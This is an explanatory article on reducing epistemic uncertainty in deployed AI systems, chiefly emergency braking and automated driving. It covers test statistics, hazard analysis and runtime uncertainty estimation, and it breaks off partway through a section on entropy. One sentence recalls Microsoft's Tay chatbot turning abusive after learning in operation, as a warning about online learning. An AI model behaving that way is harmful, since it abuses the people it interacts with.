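# Reducing epistemic uncertainty in deployed AI systems by learning before release and during operation

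## What is epistemic uncertainty, and how does a system gather knowledge offline and online?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Engineers contrast it with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and, under a given model, remains however much data anyone gathers. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) in cars, aircraft, hospitals and factories, because nobody who releases such a system knows everything about the conditions it will meet or how its trained components will respond to them. Developers can learn some of this before release from data, tests, simulation and analysis, and this is called offline knowledge. Some of it can be learned only once the system is working among real road users or patients. Knowledge gained during that period is called online knowledge, whether or not the system changes as a result.

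*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) proposed combining offline and online learning as one way to bring a system's uncertainty below a level set by a risk analysis. How much this can reduce uncertainty depends on the kind of uncertainty. More data narrows an estimate, but it does not make dice rolls predictable, and it may never reveal a possibility the designers failed to consider.

### Two planets and a third

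Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, use a thought experiment to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty. They imagine a universe that contains only two planets. An observer can model it with Newton's laws, calculating every later position from the starting positions and velocities. Or the observer can ignore the laws, record the positions repeatedly, and estimate the probability of finding a planet in each region of space. Both models fit the same universe, and both are useful.

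Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the probabilistic model. That model contains only frequencies, so it leaves a planet's exact position at a given moment to chance, no matter how many observations we make.

Epistemic uncertainty can affect either model. In the probabilistic model, it is the gap between the true frequencies and the observer's estimates, and every new observation narrows it. In the Newtonian model, it arises because the planets are treated as ideal points when they are actually lumpy bodies. The laws still hold, and adding up the forces over the actual distribution of mass would give a better answer if the observer could find out that distribution.

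Then the planets start to move in a way that contradicts both models, because a third planet is pulling on them. The observer has to rebuild the models to include another body, since measuring the two known masses more precisely will not help. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, meaning complete ignorance, within the model, of something relevant.

The paper applies the scheme to a camera that sorts objects into cars and pedestrians. Its model of the road gives a car a probability of 0.6, a pedestrian 0.3 and an unknown object 0.1, and this spread is aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt about how well the classifier performs is epistemic, and the model represents it with an extra outcome, "car or pedestrian", which the classifier never produces. When the object is a car, the model assigns 0.9 to "car", 0.005 to "pedestrian", 0.045 to "none" and 0.05 to "car or pedestrian". Further observation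 would reduce the 0.05, but handling unknown objects would require a new study of the domain and a longer list of things to recognise. The 0.1 assigned to unknown objects is a placeholder to include them in the analysis, not a measured value.

Volvo discovered a gap of this kind during testing in Australia. As The Drive reported in 2017, the company had developed its large-animal avoidance system in Sweden, using moose, and the software judged an animal's distance from the spot where it appeared to stand. Moose stay fairly level with the road, but kangaroos hop, so they appeared to the system to move closer and farther away in quick succession. The assumption that animals keep their feet on the ground was built into the model's geometry rather than represented as a parameter with an error bar, so more data on Swedish moose probably wouldn't have corrected it.

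The popular labels "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" can mislead because researchers use them differently. Gansch and Adee use "known unknowns" for epistemic uncertainty and "unknown unknowns" for ontological uncertainty. In their footnotes, Rueß and Burton use "known unknown" for aleatoric uncertainty and "unknown unknown" for epistemic uncertainty, though elsewhere they borrow "ontological" from Gansch and Adee for conditions that a specification has missed.

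### Where the boundaries blur

What counts as chance depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its toss better than by guessing. In machine learning, measuring an additional feature can likewise reduce apparent randomness, according to *JUCAL* (2026). For example, in a model that contains only positions and speeds, whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps out is largely chance. Once the model includes the direction of the pedestrian's gaze, part of that chance becomes something the developers could have learned. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates what is irreducible in practice, relative to a chosen model, from what is irreducible in the underlying theory. Nearly everything that engineers treat as random on the road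 is irreducible only in practice.

The border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is no sharper, as Gansch and Adee concede. As a rule of thumb, they treat an inaccurate model as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and an incorrect one as a sign of ontological uncertainty, with the observer's surprise as a guide. In their own example, the point-mass model leaves out the shape of the planets, which looks ontological by the letter of the definition. They class it as epistemic, presumably because the observer knows about the simplification. A graded scale may fit better. *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, from a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany that works on safe AI, describes a scale that runs from people knowing that they lack knowledge, through being unaware that they lack it, to being unable to become aware.

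Some researchers doubt that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits machine learning at all. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two terms are used for too many distinct quantities, such as the noise in the training data, the spread of a model's predictions and the error of those predictions. They would start instead from the decision to be made and the loss from a wrong decision. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, and its reducible part is how much new data should lower that loss. *Position* (2025), a paper about agents built on language models, describes rival definitions of epistemic uncertainty, based for instance on how many models remain plausible or on how far an input lies from the training data. These definitions can give opposite answers for the same simple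 example.

These objections apply most to attempts to measure a neural network's epistemic uncertainty as a single number, and less to using the distinction to decide what to do next. An engineer who specifies which model they mean can still ask whether more data would help or whether the model itself has to change.

### Ten trials and a thousand

A small calculation shows what data can and cannot do. Let *p* be the unknown rate at which a detector recognises pedestrians in test scenes. Before any test, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior and write it as Beta(1,1). After *r* successes and *s* failures, Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns the prior into the posterior Beta(*r*+1, *s*+1). Its mean is

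*m* = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the plausible values of *p* still spread, is

√( *m*(1 − *m*) / (*r* + *s* + 3) ).

The formula for the mean is Laplace's rule of succession. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) use the same prior by default when they attach confidence to safety claims.

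With 9 successes in 10 trials, the mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation about 0.10. With 900 successes in 1,000, the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation about 0.0095, so the epistemic uncertainty about *p* has shrunk by a factor of eleven. The detector itself has not improved and still fails about one time in ten. Uncertainty about *p* accounts for only 1/(*r* + *s* + 3) of the variance in the next scene's outcome, or about 8 percent after ten trials and 0.1 percent after a thousand. The rest is scene-to-scene chance, which more testing of the same detector will not reduce.

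The extra trials help people decide whether the detector is good enough. If the requirement is a success rate of at least 85 percent, the chance that the detector falls short is about 50 percent after ten trials and about two in a million after a thousand. If the requirement is 95 percent, ten trials leave roughly a 10 percent chance that the detector meets it. A thousand trials practically rule that out, which shows that the detector is not fit for use.

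All this assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success, and that the test scenes resemble those on the road. Herd and Heinemann encounter a problem with the second assumption in their example of a traffic cone detector, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Their formula gives an uncertainty of only 0.0008 (on a scale from 0 to 1) because the sample is so large. They then manually add to this uncertainty, because the count doesn't measure the quality of the dataset.

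The assumption of a constant chance of success can be badly wrong. Suppose that 900 of the thousand trials above were in dry scenes, where the detector missed 36, and 100 were in rain, where it missed 64. The total is still 100 misses, and the standard deviation for the pooled rate is still 0.0095, but the detector succeeds only 36% of the time in rain. To address this, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides up the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the designers intend a system to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. In its illustration, rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night make eight situations, each with its own estimate. A good average then no longer hides the uncertainty about situations with little evidence. The drawbacks are that each estimate rests on fewer trials and that somebody has to think of the right divisions.

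### Rueß and Burton's proposal

Traditional safety engineering assumes that a human can take over, that the system behaves regularly enough to test, and that operating conditions are well defined. Rueß and Burton argue that AI systems in open environments undermine all three assumptions. They propose that engineers manage uncertainty itself. Developers identify the relevant sources of uncertainty, keeping the list open to challenge, then quantify each source and state how certain they are of the figure. They trace how the uncertainties propagate through the chain of components, then reduce the uncertainty of the whole system below a tolerable level. Rueß and Burton give the example of less than one hazardous behaviour in 10⁹ units of operating time, but don't specify the unit.

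The running example is automated emergency braking. The system monitors the road using sensors and machine learning, and maintains a model of the positions and movements of surrounding objects. When a collision is imminent, it brakes without the driver's approval because there is no time to ask a human. Both failing to brake and braking hard for an object that does not exist can kill people.

Propagation works as follows in this case. Assume that everything except the perception unit is perfect, so that the system fails only when perception is faulty. Then

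P(failure) = P(failure | fault) × P(fault),

where the middle term is the probability that a fault in perception leads to a safety failure. If perception were faulty in one braking situation in a thousand, and one such fault in fifty had dangerous results, the system would fail in one situation in 50,000. These figures are invented, but the lesson carries over: if the fault rate is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is the failure rate, and testing the brakes will not change that.

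Rueß and Burton define "safe" using a safety envelope, the set *S* of states known to be safe. The braking function *EB* must satisfy *EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that whenever it starts from a state in *S*, it must leave the car in a state in *S*. The envelope has to include some states that the driver can no longer control but the braking system still can. They write that very little is known about how to construct such an envelope.

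The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence depends on assumptions, so it can become invalid during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a distribution shift, a change in the inputs compared with those of training and testing. The shift may invalidate the calibration behind a warning threshold, which leaves the claim based on that threshold unsupported even if the system is still safe.

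Rueß and Burton describe their text as sketchy and speculative in places, and they give "offline and online accumulation of relevant knowledge" a single line in their list of steps. They also warn that the usual methods for quantifying confidence in a safety argument can give implausible results. Their proposal is best read as a programme, since it sets the goal of reducing epistemic uncertainty but doesn't establish how much each source of knowledge can contribute.

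Automatic emergency braking has become a more useful test case since 2022 because it is now widespread but still imperfect. It is standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 release from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. A pending federal standard requires more capable systems, which must prevent collisions between vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). In preliminary tests of model-year 2025 vehicles, NHTSA found that current systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has proposed moving the major manufacturers' deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 and is asking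 for data on false braking.

### Four ways of learning in operation

"Learning in operation" covers activities with very different implications for safety. A car with emergency braking might approach a shape at the roadside at dusk, with its classifier's output split between a pedestrian and a road sign.

A car that detects an unidentified shape can try to find out what it is. Rueß and Burton describe a braking system that, when uncertain about another car's location, uses additional means of perception before choosing a manoeuvre. The system is estimating the present situation, so what it learns is out of date within seconds. Developers can prepare for this estimation offline. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a method in which developers define the classes and attributes of the operational design domain (ODD)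 at design time, and the running system computes a confidence score from live sensor data without changing the neural network.

People can also record how the encounter went. If the shape was a pedestrian and the detector missed it, that counts as one more failure under "dusk, dry", and the posterior for that situation shifts. Herd and colleagues envisage collecting such evidence in shadow mode, in which a component runs in the vehicle without affecting its safety. The evidence changes the record of performance, and with it the confidence that people may place in the system. Emergency braking already has a large public record. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, from a partnership that pools data on vehicle equipment and crashes, covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study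 Finds Systems Improving Over Time* puts the systems' effectiveness at 46 percent for model years 2015–2017 and 52 percent for 2021–2023. Vehicles with pedestrian braking had 9 percent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. These figures average over many makes and software versions, so they are weak evidence about the next version from any one make.

The manufacturer may collect the recording from dusk, add it to the training data, and then train, test and release a new version. This is a field update. The learning takes place in the organisation, which fits Gansch and Adee's description of development as a control loop in which developers adjust a product based on what they observe in the field. Until the update arrives, every car on the road runs the old version.

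The car could also adjust its own detector overnight, using what it encountered that evening. Online learning here means that a system changes its own model, parameters or stored memory while in operation. This includes a language-model agent that writes notes to itself and acts on them later, even if its weights never change. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, a companion to the paper with Burton, Rueß (2022) illustrates both the appeal and the danger of online learning. He imagines a robotic copilot that relearns how to fly a damaged aircraft during the flight, when the rules it relied on no longer apply. He also recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive soon after its release on a social network and had to be taken offline.

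Online learning is the only one of these activities that lets the system change itself without review. A bad estimate at dusk can cause a crash, and a bad record can mislead a regulator, but neither changes the system that the developer tested. Online learning can change it, and the evidence gathered offline then describes an earlier version.

### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Gathering knowledge is only one way to deal with uncertainty. Gansch and Adee identify four means, adapted from an older classification of methods for handling faults. Prevention keeps uncertainty out, for example through a simpler architecture or a narrower ODD. Removal replaces ignorance with knowledge. Tolerance lets the system cope with the uncertainty that remains, and forecasting estimates how much remains and how much more is likely to appear. Gansch and Adee explicitly split removal between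 development and use, and the table extends this split to the other three means.

| Means | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Choose a simple design; restrict the ODD | Keep the system inside the ODD |
| Removal | Safety analysis, experiments, tests | Field observation, followed by updates |
| Tolerance | Build in redundant sensors and a fallback | Detect uncertainty and switch to the fallback |
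| Forecasting | Estimate the remaining uncertainty before release | Revise the estimate as the record grows |

A fallback is a simpler, trusted behaviour that takes over when the main function is unreliable. For emergency braking, tolerance might mean using cameras and radar with overlapping fields of view, so that the system can still detect obstacles when there is glare on a lens. Prevention might mean switching the function off above a certain speed. Gansch and Adee would try prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary, but their ranking overlooks the loss of the function's benefits. Switching off emergency braking at night, for example, removes uncertainty about how it performs at night, but also means it cannot save anyone then.

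For ontological uncertainty, they hope mainly to remove it during use. Designers can hardly build in tolerance for something they have not thought of, but the system will sooner or later encounter it on the road. This seems right as far as it goes, though the kangaroo example only partly supports it, because test drives in a new country encountered kangaroos before customers did. When something unforeseen is first discovered in use, the first observation may be an accident. How much must be known before release therefore depends on how bad a first surprise could be, and on whether the system has a fallback that works even when nobody has foreseen the cause.

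## How much can be learned before release?

Developers can study a situation they know about as often as time and money allow, by staging it on a test track, simulating it or collecting more pictures of it. A situation nobody has thought of has to turn up by chance in a recording or on a test drive, which may take years if it is rare.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, builds on this difference. It deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for example when a camera works exactly as its makers intended and the software still misses a pedestrian. The standard divides the scenarios that a vehicle may meet into four areas:

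| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

For emergency braking, a stationary car on a dry road in daylight probably belongs in area 1. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road belongs in area 2 if tests have shown that the detector often misses such people. For Volvo, hopping kangaroos were in area 3 until the test drives in Australia. Area 4 holds unusual situations that nobody has listed but the car would handle well.

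Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the system, or by narrowing the ODD so that the vehicle no longer meets the scenario. They shrink area 3 by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios. Each one they find moves into area 2, so the list of known problems grows before it shrinks. A short list may therefore mean that the project has not searched very hard. Neither area has to be empty at release, but the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. This is much harder for area 3 because nobody can test a scenario they have not identified.

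### Looking for hazards

The search usually starts on paper. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the situations within the ODD, pair each one with the things the vehicle might wrongly do, and estimate the harm. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for its first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For a short-lived situation, they calculate

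injury rate = rate of the situation × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability assumes that the preceding events have happened. Their examples use numbers chosen for clarity at some cost in realism.

One example is a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, which is estimated to happen about 6 times in a billion operating hours. Even if the car always hits the tree, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour. That risk was judged acceptable, so nothing was designed for it. But the car meets a vehicle stopped halfway into the lane every 50 hours. If it never reacted, and one collision in ten were fatal, somebody would die every 500 hours. To stay within a limit of one death in a billion hours, the system may fail in only one such encounter in two million.

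Developers learn from hazard analysis which mistakes matter and how reliable the system has to be. The analysis can't show that the list of mistakes is complete, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that can. They keep the list manageable by leaving out anything that affects only the cause of a mistake. Rain, for instance, makes a car more likely to miss another vehicle but doesn't change what happens when the car fails to brake, so they consider rain at a later stage.

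Some gaps are in the requirements themselves. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, asks whether people agree on what counts as a pedestrian, and under which conditions pedestrians might appear. One remedy he suggests is to require the system to detect all obstacles, human or not. Developers then don't need a complete definition of a pedestrian, which they could never have written, but a car that treats people like any other obstacle presumably loses some ability to predict what they will do next.

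Recorded driving supplies the rates that the analysis needs. BMW's framework uses data from customers' cars to find out how often a situation arises and what it looks like. Those cars carry an earlier generation of sensors, so their recordings can't show how well the new sensors will perform. The developers need a second fleet with the new sensors to measure that, and a test track with dummy targets for rare situations.

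Recordings also need to keep related conditions together. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. An engineer who estimates the two effects separately and treats them as unrelated will underestimate how often they occur together.

On the test track, the choice of tests can matter more than their number. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated results for the half-blocked lane. A team wants to know whether the distance at which a sensor detects the stopped vehicle depends on that vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the speed of the approaching car or rain. The team first changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their low values. This takes 100 runs, with 20 repeats of each setting, and the angle appears to have no effect. The team then tries all 16 combinations six times each, and these 96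 runs show that the angle does matter and that its effect depends on speed.

The example's results come from a known formula, in which the two terms that contain the angle cancel out at low speed. The first design varied the angle only at low speed, so it could not detect the angle's effect. More repeats of that design would have made the team more certain of the wrong answer.

### Simulation, labelling and built-in knowledge

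Once developers have measured the rates and the sensor errors, they can combine them in a simulation. The simulation repeatedly draws values such as speed, angle and detection distance from the measured distributions and calculates whether the car would stop in time. BMW also runs its track recordings through each new version of the software, so it does not have to repeat the drives.

Simulation shows how known factors combine, including in situations too dangerous to stage, but its assumptions about those factors may still be wrong. A simulator in which every animal keeps its feet on the ground would not have revealed Volvo's problem with kangaroos, however long it ran. Simulation is also useful for directing the remaining work. Werling and colleagues vary the inputs to see which ones most affect the estimated risk, and whether the next step should be to collect more data or improve the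 system.

Developers also need to choose which pictures to label, since a person may have to mark every pedestrian in each one. In active learning, they train a model on a small labelled set, run it on a large pool of unlabelled pictures, label those with the most uncertain predictions, and train again. A common method is to train several models and look for pictures on which their predictions differ. Suppose that five models all give a probability of 0.5 that a shape in thick fog is a pedestrian. For a picture of someone carrying a large box, two models give 0.95 and three give 0.2. The average is 0.5 for both pictures, but labelling the second will probably help more, because the first may contain too little information for any label to make a difference.

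Selecting pictures this way reduces ignorance where the models' outputs are uncertain or in conflict. It misses pictures on which all five models are confident and wrong, and Burton warns that a confidence score does not necessarily match the probability of being correct. It also can't select pictures that aren't in the pool. Because the selected pictures are unusually hard, the failure rate on them is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate on the road. Developers need a separate, representative test set to estimate that.

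Some things, such as a car's braking distance, do not have to be learned from pictures. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 60 km/h and 7 m/s², the deceleration that Werling and colleagues assume, this is about 20 metres. In BMW's simplified design, a short piece of conventional software compares the gap ahead with a safety distance that depends on speed. Werling and colleagues treat this check as working exactly as specified because it is so simple, and look for the uncertainty in the sensors that supply its data.

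Knowing the physics therefore removes uncertainty about the form of the relationship, but not about its inputs. If a slippery road halves the deceleration, the same formula gives 40 metres, but someone or something still has to find out that the road is slippery. Expert knowledge can also be wrong.

### Three times the target distance

An obvious alternative to all this analysis is to build the car, drive it a long way and see what happens. The distance required follows from a short calculation. Assume that failures occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate of one per *m* kilometres. The probability of driving *d* kilometres without a failure is

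P(no failure) = e^(−*d*/*m*).

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the mean distance between failures is at least *m*, the tester needs a run so long that a car with a worse failure rate would complete it without a failure at most 5 percent of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

*d* = *m* × ln 20 ≈ 3*m*.

In the test, the car has to drive about three times the target distance between failures without failing. Burton applies this to German figures. With a target of 3.85 million kilometres, the car would have to drive about 11.6 million kilometres.

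Deaths are much rarer. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, or one in about 92 million miles. Three times that distance is 275 million miles, the best-known figure from *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini converts it to 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 vehicles at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

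Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the 95 percent figure describes how unlikely the clean run would be if the car were worse than the target. It is not the probability that the car meets the target, which would also depend on how plausible that was before the test.

The test is also hard to pass. A car that exactly meets the target has only a one in twenty chance of completing the distance without a failure, and even a car that is ten times better will fail the test about a quarter of the time. If one failure occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 times the target, or 435 million miles for deaths. The developers would probably redesign the car after a fatal failure, and Zhao and colleagues note that this could make the earlier data obsolete.

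The weakest assumption is that the failure rate is constant, since roads, weather and software all change during a test. Zhao and colleagues use it as a first approximation. They argue in part that simple safety subsystems, which don't rely on machine learning, might keep the overall failure rate steady while the rest of the car changes. That depends on how good those subsystems are and whether changes elsewhere create new kinds of failure for them to catch.

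Fleets can now cover the distance RAND calculated, but only in service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Bayesian methods can combine such a record with other evidence to support later decisions, but the record did not exist when the taxis carried their first passengers. Less demanding targets can be demonstrated before release. For inspection robots on offshore rigs, Zhao and colleagues consider a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles, for which the same calculation requires only about 3,000 miles.

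### Testing the parts instead of the car

Werling and colleagues call the problem of proving safety by driving alone the "approval trap". Their way out is to test the components and calculate what the results imply for the whole car. In their example, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. With a uniform prior, the estimated failure probabilities are

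*p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002.

The system fails to brake when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the complete car without looking inside would take about 100,000 stops with no failures to reach the same estimate. The design reduces the testing needed by a factor of about 100.

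The saving in trials grows as the target gets stricter. The target for the half-blocked lane was at most one failure in two million encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, two million encounters would take 100 million hours of driving. Three independent sensors would meet that target if each failed about once in 2,450 encounters. Roughly 2,450 flawless trials could support that estimate for a sensor, about 800 times fewer than two million. All these figures are averages over the remaining uncertainty, and a 95 percent bound would require more trials.

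This result depends on the sensors failing independently, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't. Radar and lidar, for example, can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Suppose this happens in 1 percent of encounters, and each of the three sensors misses the object 10 percent of the time in those encounters and 0.1 percent of the time in all others. Each sensor's overall failure rate is then about 0.2 percent, close to the rates in the example. Treating the failures as independent gives a system failure probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the true value is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, or 24 times as high. A test with 1,000 encounters would probably not expose the error, since there is a 75 percent chance that no two sensors would fail together in any of them.

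BMW's framework tries to deal with this by estimating each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous situation and modelling the conditions that affect several sensors. In the worked example, the developers also train the three detectors on separate datasets. Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, raised doubts about this kind of calculation in his 2021 talk, before BMW's paper appeared. He called diverse sensors essential but said it is hard to determine how much they help. Faults in software or training tend to cause failures in particular situations, and nobody knows all of those situations for each subsystem, how far they overlap, or how often the car will meet them. His objection seems strongest for area 3. Developers can model a shared weakness only once they have found it, so the reliability of the factor of 100 depends on how well they search.

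### When a test score is too good

Component test scores may also be less reliable than they appear. Detectors are often judged by their recall, the share of the objects present that they find. In an example from Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), a measured recall of 99.5 percent falls to 98.76 percent after accounting for uncertainty about the test data. This raises the miss rate from one in 200 objects to about one in 81.

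Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explain the method, which uses a formalism called subjective logic. It turns *r* successes and *s* failures into three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The method treats evidence about the test itself, such as how well the data cover the ODD, the same way. It then multiplies belief and disbelief in the score by the belief in the test, and assigns the rest to uncertainty.

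In an invented example, a detector finds 995 of 1,000 pedestrians, which gives a belief of 0.993, a disbelief of 0.005 and an uncertainty of 0.002. The estimated recall is belief plus, by default, half of the uncertainty, which comes to 99.4 percent. If the developers' belief in the test data is 0.98, belief in the score drops to 0.973 and uncertainty rises to 0.022, so the estimate falls to 98.4 percent. Nobody has observed the extra misses implied by the lower estimate, which are included to allow for what the test may have failed to show.

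Fraunhofer IKS describes a calculation for a traffic-sign classifier that also adds a margin for sample size. This lowers a measured recall of 98 percent to a conservative estimate of 96 percent. The estimate falls to about 95 percent when developers also account for the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence scores match its actual success rate.

The method saves testing only in the sense that developers can argue from a component's score, with a margin for doubt, instead of driving the whole car a long distance. The margin depends on choices that more data may not settle. One is the default of counting half the uncertainty as success. If none of it counted, the estimate in the example above would be 97.3 percent. Another is how much belief to assign to the test data. Developers can count how many listed conditions their dataset covers, but that count leaves out any conditions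 missing from the list.

### What nobody has recorded yet

There is, however, a way to estimate how often unlisted conditions will turn up. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose that developers have recorded *n* encounters on the road and sorted them into types, and that *N*₁ of those types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is

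P(new type) ≈ *N*₁/*n*.

To see why, we can pick one of the recorded encounters at random and treat it as the last. Its type would have been new at that point only if no other encounter had the same type, which is true of a fraction *N*₁/*n* of the encounters.

If 120 types appear exactly once among 10,000 encounters, the estimate is 1.2 percent, or about one encounter in 83 with something outside the catalogue. The developers should probably keep collecting data. If only five types appear once, the estimate is 0.05 percent, and they may be tempted to stop.

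Many different hazards could lie behind the second result. If 500 hazards each turned up once in a million encounters, together they would account for 0.05 percent of encounters. A collection of 10,000 encounters would contain about five of them, most likely once each, so the estimate would be right, but the developers would still know nothing about the other 495. Collecting ten times as much would bring the number found to about 48, but the chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered hazard would fall only from 0.050 to 0.045 percent. Offline learning is limited in this way when the remaining risk is spread over many rare situations, because each new discovery removes very little of it.

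The estimate also covers areas 3 and 4 together, because a new type may be harmless. It holds only for driving that resembles the recordings, so a catalogue from one country's summer roads gives no estimate for winter or for another country. Rueß and Burton point out that a system's operating conditions can change over time, so even a good catalogue can go out of date.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a type. If every combination of weather, speed and road user is a separate type, most types will appear once and the estimate will stay high almost regardless of the distance driven. Broad types lower the estimate. If a catalogue had a single entry for large animals on the road, the many moose seen in Sweden would have gone under it, and the first kangaroo would not have counted as new.

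## How does a running system tell that it does not know?

A catalogue of recorded driving doesn't cover every situation, so a car will eventually meet one that is missing from it. Its emergency braking system then has a fraction of a second to detect that the classifier may be wrong. The classifier outputs a probability for each class, but these probabilities are a poor indicator of when it is wrong. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, trace the problem to training, where every label assigns all the probability to one class and so pushes the network towards extreme outputs. Developers can calibrate the network by rescaling its outputs, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that a network calibrated this way can still be confidently wrong after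 a distribution shift.

### Ensembles, random weights and distances

An ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that developers train on the same data from different random starting weights. In operation, every network classifies every picture. The networks usually agree where the training data determine the answer. Elsewhere their outputs tend to differ, so the spread serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard because they perform best in tests with altered pictures. Five networks need five times the computing and memory of one. Some cheaper versions share most of their weights, but then the members may behave almost like a single model.

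A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction averages over all the weights *w* that remain plausible after the training data *D*:

p(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ p(*y* | *x*, *w*) p(*w* | *D*) d*w*.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so the software samples weights from an approximate distribution and runs the network once per sample. A popular shortcut, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off parts of an ordinary network on each run. Ensembles, which combine separately trained networks, do better than the common approximations. The usual explanation is that separately trained networks reach different solutions, while the approximations sample variations on one solution.

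Gaussian processes build on the idea that similar inputs should have similar outputs. Suppose that the uncertainty about an output starts with a variance of 1, and that we then observe the output exactly at one point. With the most common measure of similarity, the variance left at a distance *d* from that point is

1 − e^(−*d*²/*ℓ*²),

where *ℓ* sets how quickly similarity fades. At half of *ℓ*, 22 percent of the variance remains, and at twice *ℓ*, 98 percent. Far from the data the uncertainty returns to its starting value, which is what a safety engineer would want.

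An exact Gaussian process has to compute the similarity between every pair of training examples, which means ten billion similarities for 100,000 pictures. Distances between raw pixels are also a poor measure of whether pictures show similar things. Practical designs therefore use a network to reduce each picture to a list of features, with an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer. One such design, SNGP, constrains the network so that very different pictures keep very different features, and it needs only about one run per picture.

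Distance-based detectors also use features, but they measure how far a new picture lies from the training examples, for instance from the average pedestrian and the average road sign. They also need one run, plus the distance calculation.

That extra calculation can take longer than the run itself. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports how long several methods took to process small pictures on a data-centre chip. A plain network took 1.9 milliseconds per picture, a detector that uses the density of features took 59, and one Bayesian method took 340. At 60 km/h, a car travels 3 centimetres, 1 metre and 5.7 metres in those times. Another Bayesian method took only 7 milliseconds. The paper also reports 13 seconds for an ensemble, which is hard to believe, since five runs of the plain network would take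 about 10 milliseconds.

### Disagreement in bits

Once several models have given their probabilities, a standard formula splits the uncertainty in two. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how open a question is. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The decomposition is

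total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + their disagreement.

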